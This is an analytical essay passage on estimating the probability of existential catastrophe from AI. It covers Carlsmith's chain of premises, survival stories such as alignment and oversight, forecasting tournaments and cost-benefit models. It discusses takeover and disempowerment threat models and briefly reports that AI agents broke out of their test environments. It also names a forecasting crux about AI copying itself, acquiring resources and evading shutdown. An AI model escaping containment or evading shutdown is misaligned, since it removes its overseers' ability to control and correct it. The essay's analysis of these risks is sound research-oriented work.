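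The most interesting objection is that the steps are correlated. Suppose you can't decide between two views of AI. On the pessimistic view every one of six steps has a 90 percent chance, and on the optimistic view every step has a 30 percent chance. The pessimistic view gives a total of 53 percent and the optimistic view 0.07 percent. If you find them equally plausible, your own probability should be halfway between the totals:

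0.5 × 0.90⁶ + 0.5 × 0.30⁶ = 0.266,

or about 27 percent. But suppose that you average the views at each step before multiplying. Every step then gets 60 percent, and the total is

0.60⁶ = 0.047,

which is less than 5 percent. You have lost more than four fifths of the risk without changing your mind about anything.

The mistake is that 60 percent is right only for the first step. If that step happens, you have learned something, because the pessimistic view made it three times as likely as the optimistic one did. You should now give the pessimistic view 75 percent, and your probability for the second step rises to

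0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75.

By the same reasoning, the remaining steps get about 84, 88, 89 and 90 percent, and multiplying all six gives 27 percent again. So the multiplication rule works with correlated steps, as long as each number is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith acknowledged that it is hard in practice to estimate the steps this way. Someone estimating the fifth step has to imagine a world in which companies have already deployed AI that did a trillion dollars of damage, and consider what else must be true of the people in charge.

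Several of Carlsmith's premises are probably correlated. If governments and companies are incompetent, for example, dangerous deployments, trillion-dollar failures and the loss of control all become more likely. Whether the world is much better prepared by then, the premise Shlegeris finds missing from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would also affect several premises at once. We can see the effect of correlation in the reviewers' numbers if we treat them as competing views. For the nine reviewers who answered all six questions, multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the results gives 11 percent, while averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying gives less than 6 percent.

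Some correlations work in the other direction. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into shutting down dangerous systems, which would make disempowerment less likely than it seemed beforehand. Anyone who ignored this would overestimate the risk. Correlation is a reason to think harder about each conditional probability, but it doesn't by itself show that Carlsmith's 5 percent was too low.

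### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
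- Oversight: some powerful AI would destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable it.

They compare the four to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which stops a danger unless the danger meets a hole. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that there is no technical plateau, multiplied by the chance that there is no ban if there is no plateau, and so on through alignment and oversight. The table gives their imaginary examples, with each story's chance of success if the stories to its left have failed.

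| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper applies this ratio to their chances of survival, which in fact differ only by a factor of about three. It also gives 24 percent as the lowest result for someone who puts every story between 5 and 25 percent, when the correct figure is 32.)

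Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because each story faces a serious difficulty. Companies are putting a lot of money and talent into AI, which makes a technical plateau doubtful. A ban would need cooperation between rivals who all expect to gain from cheating. AI and people may compete for resources and control, so alignment could fail. Oversight would have to work for a few thousand years, the period the paper considers. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year adds up to 63 percent over a thousand years, but only about 4 percent by 2070. The different time spans are reason enough not to compare these totals directly with Carlsmith's.

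They also offer a quick argument that the risk is at least 5 percent. If you think there is at most an 80 percent chance that one of the two plateaus saves us, then you think there is at least a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk under 5 percent, you have to be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would work. This is a useful challenge to people who find stories of doom speculative, because they are relying on survival stories that may be just as speculative. It won't persuade someone who already has that much confidence in alignment.

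In a published reply, Rory Svarc defended such confidence. He argued that countries have conflicting goals and want power, yet rarely annihilate one another, so conflict between AI and humanity need not end in destruction. Cappelen and colleagues answered that countries deter each other because they can all do serious damage, while people might have no way to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. They agreed that conflict need not lead to destruction and said they meant their arguments only to lower the probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail.

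Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, identified a survival story missing from the list, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and people survive because those systems limit one another. Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add it as a fifth. If it had a 20 percent chance of success when the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's probability of doom would drop from 6.25 percent to 5 percent. Dung argued that any survival story the list omits makes this probability too high, so the method gives an upper bound. Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound, and Dung recommends using both.

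Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt they have overestimated by much, since they think their list covers most of the plausible ways to survive. The bound also applies only to what they count as destruction, which excludes some outcomes that other people would call existential catastrophes. These include an AI government that left people free in their private lives and a future in which humanity survives for thousands of years in misery, a possibility that Kate Vredenburgh raised in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025).

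Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, because the layers are correlated, someone with no idea how reliable they are should expect a higher probability of doom than it first appears. This can happen, for example, when a person is split evenly between the strong optimist's view and the pessimist's. That person should put the risk at 33 percent, the average of 0.01 and 66. If they averaged the two views at each layer first, every layer would get 50 percent, and the answer would be the moderate optimist's 6 percent.

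### How the order of the question matters

Although Cappelen and colleagues ask about survival, their calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's, because doom requires everything on a list to go wrong. Soares thinks survival requires a long list of things to go right. For example, developers might have to solve alignment, apply the solution everywhere, and keep reckless competitors from building something worse. If survival needed six such successes and each had a 50 percent chance, humanity would have a 1.6 percent chance of surviving.

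So a person who answers "fifty-fifty" to every question can reach almost any estimate of doom, depending only on how many questions there are and how they are framed. If doom requires six steps to all happen, its chance is 1.6 percent. If it requires four layers of safety to all fail, the chance is 6 percent, and if survival requires six conditions to all be met, the chance of doom is 98 percent.

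*A model-based approach to AI existential risk* describes a later model built on Carlsmith's premises. A group that discussed this model thought his structure was biased toward optimism, but warned against simply switching to one in which survival needs everything to go right, which would be biased toward pessimism. That seems correct, because the real situation has both kinds of structure. A ban would save us even if nobody solved alignment, so the two are alternatives. But a solution to alignment might be worthless if one careless company could ignore it, and then survival would need both the solution and a way to make everyone use it.

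### What the chains can establish

The weak conclusion requires only a lower bound on the risk. If Carlsmith's six premises are each about as likely as not, the risk is above 1 percent, and other routes to catastrophe can only add to it. Ten of the twelve individual reviewers gave totals of 0.4 percent or more, which many people would consider non-negligible for a disaster of this size. A reviewer could get far below that only by giving at least one premise a very low probability, as Thorstad did, and such a low probability needs its own argument. The weak conclusion also requires that someone can reduce the risk, which the chains do not address.

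The strong conclusion is much harder to establish from Carlsmith's premises, because almost all of them must be nearly certain. A low product of their probabilities doesn't refute the strong conclusion, because it is only a lower bound, so a product of 5 percent is compatible with a true probability of 60 percent. Carlsmith could reject the strong conclusion in 2021 because he also thought that the other ways for AI to seize power added little to the risk by 2070.

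The survival stories have the opposite limitation. Anyone who gives each of the four at least a 16 percent chance, assuming the ones before it fail, has to put destruction below one half. That is a fairly easy way to reject the strong conclusion, at least for destruction as Cappelen and colleagues define it. But the stories can't establish it, because a high upper bound leaves room for a lower answer. Their pessimist, at 66 percent, might admit to a 25 percent chance that humanity survives in some way that isn't on the list, even if all four stories fail. The pessimist's total would then be

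0.656 × 0.75 = 0.492,

just under one half.

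## Can debate, evidence or track records settle the disagreement?

People who disagree about the risk from AI could try to settle the disagreement by debating, waiting for evidence, or checking who has forecast well in the past. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried all three. From June to October 2022, 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in related fields.

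Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Since nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, the organizers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. They asked participants to predict what other forecasters would answer, and rewarded those who predicted it well. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

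| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

(Extinction here includes a population below 5,000.)

The median AI expert thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did, but people within each group differed by even more. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The lowest quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the organizers' graph.

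About three quarters of the AI experts put extinction at 12 percent or less, which is far from the strong conclusion, though the question left out disempowerment. The superforecasters' spending choices suggest that they didn't reject the weak conclusion, even though they put extinction at only 0.38 percent. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war ahead of AI only when they imagined a world that spent nothing on these risks and had $50 billion to divide. These questions assumed that the money would go to existential risks, so the answers don't show that the superforecasters would take it from hospitals.

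*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other during four months of discussion. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants blamed the format. One recalled that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that replies often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the subject. Another commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

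The announcement also reports that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Arguments about machine learning can't explain that pattern. Some of the disagreement about AI probably comes from different views of how fragile the world is in general, which better video calls wouldn't resolve.

### Who has been right so far

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

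| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' in each row gives 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would show that the evidence favors the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But one wave of better language models produced all four results, so the true ratio must be much lower.

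The experts lost their advantage on climate technology. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it was, and the experts missed by more. They had predicted $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters $4.50, while the price in 2024 was $7.50. People who expect a lot from technology in general would do well on the AI questions and badly on the hydrogen one, and that may be all that happened. Over the 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule which assumes that nothing changes. (That rule would do very well on extinction too, for as long as anyone was around to keep score.)

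The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk from AI were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If accurate forecasters had been more worried about AI than inaccurate ones, or less, we would have some reason to trust their estimates of long-term risk.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favor the optimists. The fifth of AI experts who best predicted other people's answers had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts. But that fifth was five people, and nobody knows whether the skill carries over to events 80 years away. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting one another's answers. They are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

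Being right about AI progress wouldn't settle the question of risk. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times as high after it. Fast progress also doesn't seem to have made experts much more pessimistic. In Wave 9 of the institute's expert panel, in 2026, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of a comparable catastrophe by 2100 even if progress is rapid, slightly less than the 12 percent the tournament's AI experts had given without that assumption.

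### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander suggested that many tournament participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

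The skeptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, during which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two sides forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excludes a future in which people live on under AI rule.

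| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the skeptics' arguments may not explain most of these changes. Three of the six credited the attention that politicians and the public were giving to AI after GPT-4's release. Another had moved some probability from extinction to AI takeover, and may have been no less worried than before.

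Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem, because each side could list the other's best arguments fairly well afterward. However, one reader noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's views left out the first item on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' own list began with the claim that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. The omission may matter more than it seems, because a person's overall estimate of the risk can change greatly depending on whether they list what must go right or what must go wrong.

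### What would change their minds

Participants and organizers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate. They came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the most promising. Most of the questions they chose had a deadline of 2030. The table shows some of the events, with each group's median estimate of how likely the event is and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened.

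| Event by 2030 | Chance: skeptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
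| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| International agreements halt AI research for six months | 3% | 5% | 0.09% | 9% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |

Neither side would learn much from the other's experts. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median skeptic's view wouldn't change. For each group, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind by people like themselves. It is sensible to rely on trusted colleagues this way, but if both groups waited for people on their own side to change their minds first, the disagreement would last a long time.

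The question about dangerous abilities did the most to bring the two sides together, and even that was very little. Consider a skeptic with the alias Blake, who started at 0.2 percent, and a concerned participant called Yael, who started at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the abilities, Blake would barely move and Yael would go up to 30.5 percent, which widens the gap to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael would come down to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives the finding about a 22 percent chance, so the gap they should expect is

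0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

one point less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure and call this a reduction of about 5 percent.) The convergence comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and Yael relaxes.

Evidence can sway the skeptics, since the median skeptic would have become ten times as worried if evaluators had found these abilities. But someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If they saw a 20 percent chance of soon raising their estimate to 1 percent, their estimate today should already be at least 0.2 percent. Skeptics will therefore always expect most tests to come out in their favor, and only an event they consider very unlikely could make them much more worried.

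Most of these questions run until 2030, but later events already bear on some of them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The skeptics had given a 19 percent chance of a yes on the crux about AI's forecasting skill, but a yes would raise their median risk only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments that summer showed part of what the question about dangerous abilities describes, but the answer is yes only if evaluators conclude that AI can do all three things it lists in the wild.

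The five alignment researchers in the table are Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Shah and Richard Ngo. Soares was urging developers to back off in November 2026. Nanda still put the risk at 10 percent or more that autumn, about the same as the 9 percent he once gave Carlsmith's scenario. So the event would probably happen only if all three of the others halved their estimates.

### Why they still disagree

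The two sides largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics thought that robots would lag behind software, that some important tasks would still need people, and that companies might be slow to adopt powerful AI.

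At one participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When a bad outcome first happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
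| At any time in the 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The rows are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly.)

The two groups nearly agree about the next thousand years, and both medians are below one half, even though the list includes outcomes much milder than an existential catastrophe. The skeptics mostly expect trouble later, when people may have had centuries to prepare. Several of them also disliked being called unconcerned, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." These skeptics accept at least the probability part of the weak conclusion, though their estimates are a small fraction of the other side's.

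Some of the remaining disagreement had little to do with AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics tended to distrust.

Readers argued about that last difference in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. One thought it was a side effect of the positions people were defending, because a skeptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will come. Another accepted this but thought it no excuse, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader took an argument's failure to persuade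 intelligent people with a good forecasting record as a very strong sign that it isn't good enough. I would call it a moderately strong sign, because the tournament's superforecasters have since turned out to be badly wrong about AI progress, and their record on slower-moving questions is weak evidence of how well they can forecast a technology that may move faster.

### An hour at Harvard

People who haven't made up their minds are easier to persuade. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then spent 35 discussing arguments and counterarguments with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. Soares and Kestin polled the audience before and after, and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both polls.

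Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median went from the range of 40 to 60 percent to the range of 60 to 80. This makes the change look bigger than it was, since 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Of the others, 29 went up and 6 went down. Newcomers moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
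| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row represents two people who changed their minds, so it is weak evidence that experts found the talk unconvincing. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. No comparison group heard a skeptic, who might have moved the same newcomers just as far in the other direction.

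Field's respondents, by contrast, barely changed their minds after reading a short passage, even though many knew little about AI safety. An hour with a persuasive author is a stronger influence, but a change in opinion right after a talk doesn't show that the opinion has become more accurate or will last.

Agreement with the weak conclusion had much less room to rise. Before the event, 93 percent of the audience already agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterward 96 percent did.

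### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think neither debate nor track records can make estimates of existential risk from AI credible. They object to policymakers treating these estimates like other forecasts, because no validated model or method produced them. They reissued their 2024 essay in October 2026 because p(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever. In a new preface, they write that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that they generally favor putting numbers on forecasts. Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

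They see three ways in which a forecaster could convince a skeptic. One is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. Freitas Groff tried to find comparable events and got estimates from 5 to 60 percent for the chance of AI taking control of humanity's resources, a range so wide that it rather supports their point. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably yield a tiny probability, but one based on today's technology, not the kind people worry about.

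Another way to estimate the risk is to calculate it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur and what damage they would do. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, backed by a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to AI extinction, and they argue that a record can't reveal whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who makes the same forecasts but never gives a probability below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to confidently tell the two apart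 with a common scoring rule.

The number is so large because hardly any of these events are rare. With a different set of questions, the rival would be easy to catch. Suppose that both forecast only one-in-a-million events. If the rival's 1 percent were right and the events were independent, the chance that none of 300 would happen is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049,

or about 5 percent. A few hundred quiet outcomes would therefore count heavily against the rival. Even so, they wouldn't show whether a forecaster was exaggerating about AI in particular, and on that point Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

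Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can transform the world are more likely to work on it, and in AI safety a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment to the cause. They think something similar applies to forecasters, many of whom have ties to effective altruism. That may be true of forecasters in general, but only 9 percent of the tournament's superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42 percent of the experts. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters could also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave those aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high or too low.

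Molly Hickman, a coauthor of the tournament paper, replied a few weeks after the original essay appeared. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that probabilities for unique events are useful, including for policy, partly because they let us hold people accountable for their predictions about AI progress. This works for test scores and medals, but it has limits, because the tournament's follow-up found no clear relationship between accuracy on such questions and beliefs about extinction.

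Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, gives a better reply in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that people making decisions about complex topics already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. People who refuse to give a number still base their decisions on a judgment, but one that is harder for others to examine.

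Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. A reader of the original essay asked how they can be confident about what would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it, a related point that they would find hard to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader thought the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

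### Which conclusion loses more

The criticism hurts the strong conclusion more, because "more likely than not" is a claim about a number. Suppose that someone can't decide between an argument that puts the risk at 1 percent and one that puts it at 90. To end up above one half, they have to give the second argument at least 55 percent of the weight:

0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.4995.

Without a validated method, a weight of 60 percent seems hard to defend over one of 50 percent. People who insist that catastrophe is unlikely face the same problem.

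The weak conclusion can rest on much cruder judgments because, as Chappell argued, a little weight on one high estimate keeps the average up. Someone torn between 1 percent and one in a million would have to be about 99.9 percent sure of the lower figure to reach an average of 1 in 100,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rules out that sort of confidence too.

They could reply that these weights are also made up, and that the same arithmetic would have us preparing for an alien invasion. This objection, which is much like Thorstad's complaint about unearned probabilities, means that the weak conclusion can't rest on ignorance alone and needs some evidence that sets AI apart from aliens. Such evidence exists, since companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and their agents have already done things that nobody wanted. We can't derive a percentage from either fact, but Narayanan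 and Kapoor accept that qualitative evidence can be informative.

They "strongly disagree" with the substance of the 2023 statement on extinction risk, though they praise the decision to leave out numerical estimates. Their case against such estimates can't justify that disagreement, because a lack of reliable estimates is no reason to think the risk is small. They need a separate argument for giving it a lower priority than pandemics or nuclear war.

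## Does it matter for policy which conclusion is true?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to base policy on estimates of extinction risk. But if the same policies made sense whether the risk was 2 percent or 20 percent, governments wouldn't need a precise estimate. A reader commenting on an essay by the writer Richard Hanania thinks that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of human extinction call for very similar policies, because in either case we should try to make the chance a few orders of magnitude smaller.

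The opposing view is that more burdensome measures need a higher probability of danger to justify them. In January 2026 Dario Amodei criticized people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, a law that makes companies test their models will have done little harm, whereas a worldwide halt might have delayed cures for diseases by years.

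### A break-even rule

Each view is right about some measures, and a simple rule shows which. Write p for the probability of catastrophe, f for the fraction of that risk a measure would remove, and c for the cost of the measure as a share of everything a catastrophe would destroy. The measure lowers the expected loss by p × f, so it is worthwhile when

p × f > c,

or in other words when p is greater than c / f.

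A measure that costs 0.1 percent of what is at stake and removes a tenth of the risk is worth taking when the risk is above 1 percent (0.001 / 0.1). One that costs 10 percent and removes half of the risk is worth taking only when the risk is above 20 percent (0.10 / 0.5). The table shows the net gain from each measure as a percentage of what is at stake.

| Risk of catastrophe | Costs 0.1%, removes a tenth | Costs 10%, removes half |
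| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | −0.05 | −9.75 |
| 2% | +0.1 | −9 |
| 20% | +1.9 | 0 |
| 60% | +5.9 | +20 |

People who put the risk at 2 percent and people who put it at 20 percent should both adopt the less demanding measure. The difference between them matters a great deal for the more demanding measure, which at 2 percent would sacrifice far more than it protected. But justifying that measure doesn't require the strong conclusion, because someone who puts the risk at 25 percent should adopt it too. The threshold is one half only for unusually demanding measures, such as one that sacrifices 40 percent of what is at stake to remove 80 percent of the risk.

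Few real policies cost nearly that much. Suppose the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption, as in Jones's work on spending. Then 0.1 percent of what is at stake is about two months' consumption, which people could pay by consuming 1.8 percent less for ten years. Ten percent is 18 years' consumption, which people couldn't pay in a decade even if they consumed nothing. Only a lasting loss could be that large, such as never getting the medicines that AI would have invented.

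### What the rule leaves out

It is easy to leave forgone benefits like these out of c. Suppose, as Jones (2023) does in *The A.I. Dilemma*, that 1 percent of people die each year and that AI could halve that rate. Each year of delay would then cost about 0.5 percent of people their lives. To save as many lives as it costs, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point per year. That is a quarter of a 2 percent risk, but only a fortieth of a 20 percent risk. (The bar is lower if we count years of life instead of lives, since most people who die in a given year are old.)

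A measure can also create risks. If only careful companies stop, careless ones may build the most powerful systems. Suppose a halt removes half of a 20 percent risk but adds a 4 percent risk from someone more careless building these systems first. The net reduction is then 6 percentage points instead of 10, and the halt no longer justifies a loss of 10 percent.

Counting future generations makes the stakes much larger. If only people now alive bear the cost, c shrinks to almost nothing and nearly every measure is worth taking. Shulman and Thornley see this as a problem, because the argument would then imply that governments should reduce the risk even at extreme cost to the present generation, and they think democratic governments can't adopt such a policy. But future people would bear much of the cost of a permanent ban on AI, so counting them would add to both sides of the rule in that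 case.

The rule also doesn't account for who agreed to take the risk. Jones told SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be willing to take gambles that the average person would refuse. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think such people seem exceptionally tolerant of existential risk. But poor people might also accept more risk than rich people, since in Jones's model they benefit more from extra consumption.

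### How much risk is growth worth?

The economic models replace the single number c with assumptions about growth, death and people's attitudes to risk. In the simpler of Jones's two models of growth and extinction, using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but could end humanity in any year. A year of an American's life is now worth about six years of average consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. In the model, people should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

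With a yearly risk of 1 percent, a figure Jones made up, growth divided by risk is 10. How soon the value of a year of life rises from six to ten depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People with this utility should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but expose them to a one in three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, growth divided by risk is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so they should never switch the AI on.

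Jones also considers people who are more averse to risk. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and in Jones's model even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, these people should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have taken a total risk of 4 percent.

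In his other model, people face a single risk of extinction, at the moment they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting if AI brings 10 percent growth, if it brings infinite wealth at once, and if it brings 10 percent growth and doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans |
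| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A risk of 25 percent, the median answer at the Summit, is five times the most that people with a risk aversion of 2 should accept if AI only makes them richer. If AI also doubles their lifespans, the same risk becomes acceptable, because longer lives offset the deaths directly, while the utility from extra consumption soon nears its ceiling. At 60 percent, people should refuse the risk in every case in the table except infinite wealth under logarithmic utility. Raising an estimate from 25 to 60 percent could therefore reverse the decision, but two people who both say 25 percent could disagree about it because they expect different medical gains from AI.

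Jones found that giving more weight to the future can make people more willing to risk extinction. Suppose AI brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate. A planner who has a risk aversion of 2 and hardly discounts the future should then accept up to a 91 percent risk of extinction, because the lower death rate benefits so many later generations. If AI brought the wealth but didn't lower the death rate, the limit would be 3.1 percent.

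Few people would treat the 91 percent figure as advice, and Jones points out features of the model that favor taking risks. It treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. It also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has lowered the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which extends his simpler model for effective altruists, adds the option to wait and allows for growth without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks.

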